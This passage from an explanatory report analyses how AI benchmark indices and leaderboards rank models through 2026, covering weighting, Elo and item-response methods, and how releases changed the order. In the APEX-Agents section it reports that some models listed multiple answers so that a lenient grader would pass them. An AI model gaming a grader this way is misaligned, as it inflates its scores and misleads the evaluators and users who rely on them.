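where each s is a benchmark score on a common scale and the weights w add up to 1. The current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth 25%. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, calculates the category scores separately. Raschka (2026) gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The average is 26.05, and the model's official index score is 26.0.

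Elo ratings have to be converted before they can go into such an average. For AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on simulated business projects, Artificial Analysis uses (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1500 becomes 0.5. The benchmark makes up 15% of the index, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. A model would need to solve another 7.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10%, to gain as much.

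The weight given to each test is a judgement about what matters, and it can decide which model ranks first. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. Artificial Analysis found Fable better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and Astra better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Moving a little weight from one pair of tests to the other would have broken the tie in either direction.

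### Item response theory

A weighted average needs every model to have taken every test. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The usual formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It is the same S-shaped curve again, but here the fit has to estimate the difficulties and the capabilities together.

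Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 1, and a model that has taken both scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The curve gives 73% when C is one unit above D and 27% when it is one unit below, so the hard benchmark must be two units more difficult. We can set the difficulties to 0 and 2. Model X has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 40%, which gives it a capability of 2 + ln(0.4/0.6), or 1.59. Model Y has taken only the easy one and scored 80%, which gives it a capability of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so it ranks below X despite having twice the raw score.

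The comparison depends entirely on the models that link the two benchmarks. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at everything else.

Epoch AI's scale also uses arbitrary units, and GPT-5 scores 150.00 on it. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6 (interval 156.4 to 165.9) and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 158.3 (interval 154.6 to 165.9). In June the Artificial Analysis index also had these two models close together but in the opposite order, with Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. Epoch gives each model one score regardless of reasoning setting, while Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately.

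### How a newcomer can reorder old models

Suppose an index divides each score by the best score on that benchmark and then averages the results. Model A scores 40 and 60 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 30 and 72. The best scores are 40 and 72, so A gets (40/40 + 60/72)/2, or 0.917, and ranks above B, which gets (30/40 + 72/72)/2, or 0.875.

Then model C arrives with 80 and 50. The best score on the first benchmark is now 80.

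| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Index before C | Index after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0.917 | 0.667 |
| Model B | 30 | 72 | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 | | 0.847 |

C takes first place, as it should, but B also overtakes A, even though neither A nor B has changed. C doubled the best score on the first benchmark, which halved the value of every point there, including A's lead over B. B's lead over A on the second benchmark kept its full value.

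Elo ratings can produce the same effect. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, so A leads. C is then added and loses to A by 60 to 40 and to B by 90 to 10. When every pair has been compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks competitors by their total wins, and B now has 130 to A's 120. B moves ahead even though A still wins most of their comparisons. This can happen only if the results don't fit a single scale of strength, for instance because B is good at the tasks on which C is poor.

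A new model can also reorder existing models under item response theory. In the earlier example, X ranked above Y because one model's results put the hard benchmark two units above the easy one in difficulty. If a new model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 42% on the hard one, its results alone would put the difference at 1.3 units. Fitting both models together gives a difference of about 1.65. X's estimated capability then drops to about 1.25, below Y's 1.39.

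Adding a new agent doesn't change the success rates or time horizons of existing agents. METR fits a separate curve to each agent and bases task lengths on how long the tasks take people.

### Fixed scales, anchors and frozen ratings

The first example is easy to fix by dividing by a constant instead of the best score so far. A plain average of the raw scores gives A 50 and B 51 both before and after C arrives. Artificial Analysis takes this approach when it converts AA-Briefcase ratings using fixed limits of 500 and 2500. However, once several models pass 2500, they all get the maximum and the converted scores no longer distinguish them. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to move the limits as models improve.

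Fixing one model's rating as an anchor stops the whole Elo scale from drifting. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis now holds DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and fits every other rating relative to it. But the other models can still move relative to one another. In the example with 130 and 120 wins, B would still rank above A if C's rating were fixed.

When Artificial Analysis adds a model to its index, it freezes the model's AA-Briefcase rating for use in the index. Comparisons with later models can still change the live rating on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, but they don't affect the index. The index therefore keeps early errors. If a model enters with a rating of 1500 and further comparisons show that 1440 is more accurate, its index score stays 0.45 points too high, which is enough to break a tie. For this reason, Raschka warns that readers can't always reconstruct the official total from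 the scores on a model's page.

### When the operator changes the method

A ranking can also change without any new tests if the operator changes how it calculates scores. In July 2025 Arena, whose chat leaderboard uses the same kind of rating, began giving comparisons less weight the more often their models appeared, because new and retired models had too little influence. This widened the scores' confidence intervals, and since models with overlapping intervals can share a rank, the new table had more ties.

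In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year (METR, 2026). The estimate since 2019 hardly changed. The uncertainty ranges of the two post-2023 estimates overlap, so the difference between them may not be real. METR's measurements changed again in March, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves.

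Re-basing can mislead anyone who compares ratings from different months. In June, Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1638 on GDPval-AA, which put it 638 points above human experts. Artificial Analysis adopted a new anchor in the autumn, under which a rating of 1638 means 38 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or a 55% chance of beating it.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed more thoroughly. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* lists the ten tests that made up version 4.0, which came out in January 2026. When version 5.0 replaced its predecessor in October, none of the ten was left in its original form. The weights, in per cent, moved as follows:

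| Test | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (September) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| tau3-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 16 | 10 | 10, new version | 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | – | – | – | 15 |
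| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt (physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10, new version |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10, new version |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15, new version |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
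| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Artificial Analysis gives saturation as one reason for these changes. Another is that private tasks are harder for laboratories to train on. Only 35% of the weight in version 5.0 comes from tests carried over unchanged from the previous version.

Several of Artificial Analysis's revisions altered the order. Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first under version 3.0 with 73 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. Version 4.0 replaced a general-knowledge test, a mathematics competition and a set of programming puzzles with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, which moved Gemini to third. The Decoder reported the new scores as 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

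The move to version 4.1 is easier to examine because there are two sets of scores from nine days apart. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) copied the version 4.0 scores on 7 June, and Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1 on 16 June. The new version replaced three agent tests with harder versions, dropped a saturated instruction-following test, and raised the agent category's share from 25% to 34%.

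| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

The top two kept their places, but their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from about three or four points to about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to two points ahead, and tied MiniMax M3. MEO Advisors' list doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, so part of DeepSeek's gain could come from a different setting. Even so, a buyer using the index to choose between MiMo and DeepSeek would have had reason to pick MiMo on 7 June and DeepSeek on 16 June.

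An August update had a smaller effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three of the question-and-answer tests to a newer grader model and adopted a corrected version of tau3-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained the most, at 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top.

The operator also decides when to change the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. It then released two revisions within the month. Under version 4.2, Fable 5.1 was first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 replaced tau3-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and moved to the new Terminal-Bench, and the two models tied at 53. Astra's seven-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench alone contributed 0.7 index points.

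A new version also leaves gaps in the table, because Artificial Analysis doesn't immediately have scores for every old model. Of the models in Raschka's gallery, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score. Raschka therefore shows each model's version 4.3.2 score on a separate card and lets readers sort by either version, but never mixes the two in one ranking.

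## How have particular model releases changed the rankings?

First place on the main agent leaderboards changed many times in 2026, but some leads were much larger than others. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the Remote Labor Index in November with nearly twice the score of the next two models. On GDPval-AA, which tests office work, the current leader is expected to beat the runner-up in only about 51% of comparisons. Several well-known releases tied for first place or missed it, and Anthropic's new models often displaced its older ones.

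### Opus 4.6 and the figure of 18.4%

In Mercor's first APEX-Agents results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, completing 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 ranked second with 23.0%. Vidgen and colleagues found that this gap was not statistically significant, although both models were significantly ahead of the other six. Gemini 3 Flash led in law, GPT-5.2 led in consulting, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first in investment banking.

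Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge model, so it graded its own output as well as the other models'. Experts checked 84 of its verdicts on its own output and found one wrong pass, about the same rate as for the other models. That is reassuring, but 84 verdicts are too few to rule out a slight preference for its own output, which could be enough to produce a one-point lead.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, scored 29.8%. "Jumping from 18.4% to 29.8% in a few months is insane," Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in TechCrunch's *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all*. The article also calls the result a huge jump from the previous best, so a reader could easily take 18.4% for the old record.

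The old record in Mercor's paper was 24.0%. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 18.4%, as had Gemini 3 Pro. Foody was almost certainly comparing Claude models with each other, because Mercor did so again in May, when it wrote that Opus models had gone from 18.3% to 42.5% in about six months. The quoted figures therefore describe Anthropic's progress of 11.4 points, which was about twice its lead over other companies.

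Opus 4.6's lead may have been even smaller. Statista's *APEX-Agents score* (2026), which reproduces Mercor's ranking of 13 February, lists GPT-5.2 Codex in second place. If Gemini 3 Flash's score was still 24.0%, GPT-5.2 Codex must have scored at least that much, so Opus 4.6 led by at most 5.8 points.

### Later leaders on APEX-Agents

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro later in February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists the model's score as 33.5%, 3.7 points higher than Opus 4.6. The table is the developer's own, but its figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro match Mercor's.

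The next change was larger. In May, Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a score of 49.6% for the model, which is from Google's smaller and faster line. That was about 11 points above GPT-5.5's 38.4%, the best competing score Mercor mentioned that month. Opus 4.8 came out soon afterwards and scored 42.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. This was 8.6 points better than Opus 4.7 but still 7.1 points behind Gemini.

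In July, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader with 43.5%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash had scored 49.6% in May. Mercor had probably taken Gemini's score down, since Opus 5 could not otherwise have led. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that Mercor discovered in early July that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The grader checked whether the right answer was present, so an agent that calculated a figure with both the mean and the median passed if either was correct. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, but does not name them. If Opus 4.8's score still stood, Opus 5 was one point ahead of another Anthropic model.

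On 8 September Mercor moved its benchmark to version 1.1, which has 240 tasks instead of 480 and a judge model that gives no credit for hedged answers. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, as it had on the old version, but the order below it changed. Its September score was 25 points higher than Opus 5's in July, but that gap doesn't measure progress because Mercor also made the tasks clearer, which raised scores in general.

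Agents that read the office correspondence do better on the new version. An email or chat message often contains the information needed to settle an ambiguous request, such as the method a firm prefers for a calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%. Kimi K3's success rate was 29.7 points higher on the tasks where it did search, the largest such difference for any model. Bennett and colleagues think that failing to search lowered both models' scores. Their low rankings may therefore be due more to how rarely they search than to gaps in their knowledge of finance or law.

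The table lists the releases whose effect on the order is known. All scores are for a single attempt.

| Release | Month (2026) | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (in the first results) | January | 24.0% | First, by 1.0 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 29.8% | First, by up to 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 33.5% | 3.7 above Opus 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | 49.6% | First, by about 11 |
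| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 42.5% | Second, 7.1 behind |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 43.5% | First, after Mercor removed some scores |
| *New tasks and judge: scores not comparable with those above* | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 68.6% | First |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 75.5% | 6.9 above Fable 5.1, 2.0 above Opus 5.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 82.4% | First, by 6.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 84.2% | First, by 1.8 |
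| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 80.1% | Third, 4.1 behind |

Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Google's Argon first after its release, with three Anthropic models directly behind it. A month later, Google's Carbon overtook Argon by a much smaller margin, and it was still first in Mercor's ranking on 22 November.

By then Google had also released Gemini 4 Neon. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks Neon first in consulting, with 95.3%, but its overall score must be lower than Carbon's. At the same reasoning setting, Neon scored 74.1% in law and was outside the top three in banking, where the third-placed model scored 80.9%. Each of the three jobs has 80 tasks, so Neon's average is at most 83.4%, compared with Carbon's 84.2%. The same maximum applies to Neon's other listed setting.

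Artificial Analysis publishes a separate table for the older tasks, and its order is quite different from Mercor's. In its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which uses 452 tasks and the firm's own grading, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash is second with 47.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score is close to the one Mercor reported in May, though the model seems to have disappeared from Mercor's table in July.

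### Office work from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5

The table of GDPval-AA leaders lists each model at its best setting. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap. Ratings in two rows are comparable only if the scale did not change between them.

| Date (2026) | First | Second | Gap | Expected wins for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2, 1428 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1399 | 29 | 54% |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, 1606 | GPT-5.2 | nearly 150 | 70% |
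| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1633 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1606 | 27 | 54% |
| 6 March | GPT-5.4, 1667 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1633 | 34 | 55% |
| 29 April | GPT-5.5, 1777 | Claude Opus 4.7, 1753 | 24 | 53% |
| 3 June | Claude Opus 4.8, 1890 | GPT-5.5, 1769 | 121 | 67% |
| *New scale: human experts at 1000* | | | | |
| June | Claude Fable 5, 1818 | Claude Opus 4.8, 1638 | 180 | 74% |
| *New scale: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600* | | | | |
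| 26 November | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 | Muse Wonder Full, 1857 | 9 | 51% |

The January ratings come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) then reported the first wide lead of the year, held by Opus 4.6. In March, Opus 4.6 was rated 1579 with reasoning switched off, 117 points above GPT-5.2 at its highest setting. OpenAI also released GPT-5.3 Codex in February, but its rating of 1459 was almost the same as GPT-5.2's 1462, so it did not change the top of the rankings.

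Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 twelve days after Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reported that the new model had taken the lead from Opus 4.6, but that its score was within the 95% confidence interval of Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while Opus 4.6 used 160 million. Sonnet costs less per token, but running it through the whole test cost slightly more.

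OpenAI retook first place from Anthropic in early March, when GPT-5.4 led Sonnet 4.6 by 34 points, with overlapping intervals. By 29 April, Artificial Analysis rated Sonnet 4.6 at 1676 and GPT-5.4 at 1674. Neither model had changed, but new models had entered and the judges had made more comparisons, and the refitted ratings raised Sonnet 4.6 by 43 points and GPT-5.4 by seven. The two were then nearly tied for third place among models, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

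Opus 4.8 had a much firmer lead. On 3 June Artificial Analysis gave it an interval from 1856 to 1925, while GPT-5.5's ended at 1800. It was also 137 points above Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the month before.

Later in June, Opus 4.8's rating dropped 252 points to 1638 because the benchmark switched to a new scale anchored to human experts. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, dates the change to 15 June. The old version set GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000 and used a single judge model and a limit of 100 turns. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 only shrank from 121 points to 107, so it does not seem to have depended on one version of the test.

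The widest lead in the table belongs to Fable 5, and the model it displaced was again Anthropic's, only weeks old.

The current ratings use a later scale, but they show roughly what happened over the summer. Among the top 15 entries, the only models that Artificial Analysis lists as released before October are Anthropic's. Opus 5, from July, has a rating of 1730. Fable 5.1, from early September, has 1767, and Opus 5.5, from later that month, has 1866. On these ratings, a new Anthropic model replaced an older one in first place twice in September, first by 37 points and then by 99. The tables published at the time may have looked different, because the ratings have changed since then.

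Meta and Moonshot caught up with Anthropic in October. Opus 5.5 ranks first, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full and ten ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the uncertainty intervals are about 26 points either way, so the three models are effectively tied. OpenAI led in January, March and April but now has no entry in the top 15.

### Ties and near misses on the Intelligence Index

In March, GPT-5.4 took first place in office work, but in the same week it only matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's composite index. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, called the index result a "virtual tie" in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*.

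The index did not separate the two models, but their results on individual benchmarks differed widely. On AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Gemini scored +33 and GPT-5.4 scored +10. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 16th with a rating of 1311, 356 points below GPT-5.4. A gap that size implies that judges would prefer GPT-5.4's documents in 89% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 was therefore the easy choice for a company that wanted an agent for office work.

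*Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking* reports a narrow lead for Opus 4.8, with 61.4 points to GPT-5.5's 60.2. The gap in office work was wider at the time, at 121 rating points. The article also shows that Anthropic had a model that was stronger at hacking, Mythos, which was available only to selected partners. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos wrote working attacks on Firefox for 70.8% of targets, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

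| Release | Date (2026) | Place on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | Level with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | First, 61.4 to GPT-5.5's 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | First, with 63 on 6 August |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | First on version 4.2, level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on version 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Level with GPT-6 Astra |

The fall from 63 to 53 reflects harder tests in the index's later versions, not weaker models. Opus 5's score of 63 comes from Artificial Analysis's August update. That month, Grok 4.6 tied Opus 5 at 59 points on the separate Agentic Index, though the scores are rounded to whole numbers and could have differed by almost a point. The two are not tied on GDPval-AA, where Opus 5 is now 15th and Grok 4.6 ranks lower.

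A release can also move a laboratory up several places without taking first place. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among laboratories, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. On 30 September Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra at 60% of the cost per task, and Google returned to the top three. The index changed version between those dates, but that alone is unlikely to have moved Google past four competitors.

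### Coding, and one model with two scores

APEX-SWE is Mercor's benchmark for software engineering. Its 200 tasks involve either building and connecting systems ("integration") or diagnosing faults ("observability"). In May, Opus 4.8 ranked only fourth in integration, but its ten-point lead in observability put it in first place overall, 3.8 points ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Release | Month (2026) | Score | Effect |
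|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 45.3% | First, by 3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | about 65% | First, by 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, re-released | by July | 54.8% | First, 9.5 above Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 54.7% | Second, 0.1 behind |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 67.6% | First in November, by 1.2 |

Fable 5 appears twice because its score changed. Mercor's *Model releases* first reported a lead of 20 points, which implies a score of about 65% if Opus 4.8 was the runner-up. Anthropic later re-released the model, and Mercor measured 54.8%. Fable 5 still ranked first, but its lead had halved. A buyer who recognized the name and had seen only the first report would have expected a score about ten points higher than the available model's.

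Other companies came close during the summer. Grok 4.5 entered in second place and took the lead in integration. Opus 5 then took over the integration lead and finished a tenth of a point behind Fable 5 overall. That gap is smaller than the half point one task is worth on a single pass through this benchmark, so the two were nearly tied.

Anthropic's models hold the top five places on Mercor's page of 22 November. Opus 5.5 leads with 67.6%, followed by Sonnet 5.5 (66.4%), Opus 5 (63.7%), Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 (58.9%). Opus 5 and Fable 5 both score higher than they did in July, and Opus 5 has overtaken Fable 5. The page lists both at their maximum reasoning setting. A higher setting than in July would explain the rise, though Mercor does not give a reason.

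### Fable 5.2 and the widest leads

The largest lead of the year was on the Remote Labor Index. In the first results, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six of the 240 freelance projects (2.5%). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026.

| | October 2025 | November 2026 |
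|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% (best agent) | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% |
| Next | – | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% each |

If the previous record was 21%, Fable 5.2 raised it by about 20 points, slightly more than all the releases of the preceding year combined. The figures come from Anthropic's launch table, which compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra might have scored closer to Fable 5.2.

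Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games with unexplained rules, started even lower. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led with 0.26%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter. The later scores in this table are for the standard setup, which uses the same software for every model.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
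| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

Opus 5 made the first large jump, from almost nothing to 30%, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from ability. ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient in April, but that can explain only a small part of the rise. In Mowshowitz's reviews of the two November models, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly nine points. Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

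Fable 5.2 did not lead everywhere. This table shows where it stood on six leaderboards in late November.

| Leaderboard | Fable 5.2 | Place among models | Leader, or nearest rival if Fable 5.2 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 1st | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% |
| OpenWorldEngineer | 54.6% | 1st | GPT-6 Astra, 44.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% | 1st | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% |
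| APEX-Accounting | 70.4% | 3rd | Gemini 4 Argon, 71.5% |
| APEX-Agents | 80.1% | 3rd | Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2% |
| GDPval-AA | 1830 | 5th | Opus 5.5, 1866 |

OpenWorldEngineer is a Mercor benchmark of long engineering and research problems, which agents solve with real computing resources. Fable 5.2 leads it by ten points, with a margin of error of about eight points on each score. In accounting, the top three models are within 1.1 points of one another and the margins of error are close to five points, so there is little difference between first and third place.

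The GDPval-AA result is the most surprising of the six, because GDPval-AA and the Remote Labor Index both require finished professional work. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. On GDPval-AA's office tasks, however, judges can be expected to prefer Opus 5.5, the older model, in about 55% of comparisons.

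## How long does a model stay first, and why so briefly?

Since early 2024, a model that takes first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically kept it for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 kept it for almost a year. One reason for the difference is that the leading companies now release strong models every two months or so. Another is that Epoch AI counts a model as first even if it is ahead by only a third of a point, although current top models' scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction.

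### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's index puts results from more than 50 benchmarks on one scale. In a study announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI compared models in order of release, starting with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A model became the leader if it scored higher than every earlier model, and its lead lasted until the next leader's release.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks.

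Epoch AI later published a full set of scores dated 1 September, from which the whole succession can be worked out:

| Release | Model | Company | Score | Gain over previous leader | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
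| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
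| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
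| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | 84 by 1 September |

The 16 completed leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 48 days, which agrees with the July study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date is six days later in the new data than in the study, so o1's lead is 104 days here instead of 98.

These figures describe general ability, not only agent work. None of the seven Opus models Anthropic released between May 2025 and July 2026 led Epoch's index, but Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all led agent leaderboards. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. The index also leaves out leaderboards that use Elo ratings, presumably including GDPval-AA, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

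Leads on GDPval-AA have been shorter. At least five models held first place in the 124 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, an average of 25 days or less each. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each led for 12 days at most.

### Was Fable 5 ever first?

Fable 5 took first place on several agent leaderboards as soon as it came out on 9 June. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a GDPval-AA rating of 1932, 42 points above Opus 4.8's rating from the week before and 163 above GPT-5.5's. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) also listed it as the new leader on FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, with 90% to Opus 4.8's 83%.

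On Epoch's index, its place depends on when one looks:

| Epoch AI's scores | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 161 | 160 | Fable 5 |
| July study | 161.00 | 161.29 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 1 September | 162.48 | 161.71 | Fable 5 |

The June scores come from the news site ProPakistani, which reported that Epoch AI had announced Fable 5 as the new leader. A few weeks later, Epoch's own study still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first, so Fable 5 had not yet led. By September, Fable 5 was in first place and had already led for as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

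New results change existing scores on this index, and Epoch AI had just added seven benchmarks to it in early July, which may have changed the order. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35 in another of Epoch AI's 2026 datasets, so its score has varied by 2.4 points, three times the gap between it and Fable 5 in September. Epoch AI says such shifts rarely reorder the models much, but here a shift of about a point determined whether a model had ever been first.

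The list of past leaders changes too. The July study and the September scores both list 17 leaders after GPT-4, but only the September list includes Fable 5, so at least one model counted as a leader in July must have lost that status by September.

The leaderboards also compared Fable 5 with different rivals. Artificial Analysis named GPT-5.5 as the closest model from another company, nearly five points behind on its index. Epoch's index also includes GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power on each answer. In its July data, Fable 5 was 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and 0.3 points behind the Pro version.

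### The arithmetic of staggered releases

Suppose three laboratories improve at the same rate and each releases a model every 21 weeks, on schedules seven weeks apart. Every new model then takes first place and loses it seven weeks later. The leader is whichever laboratory released a model most recently, even though none is better than the others.

The rate of progress doesn't affect the length of these leads, only the size of each step. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Seven weeks of progress is therefore worth

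14 × 7/52 ≈ 1.9 points,

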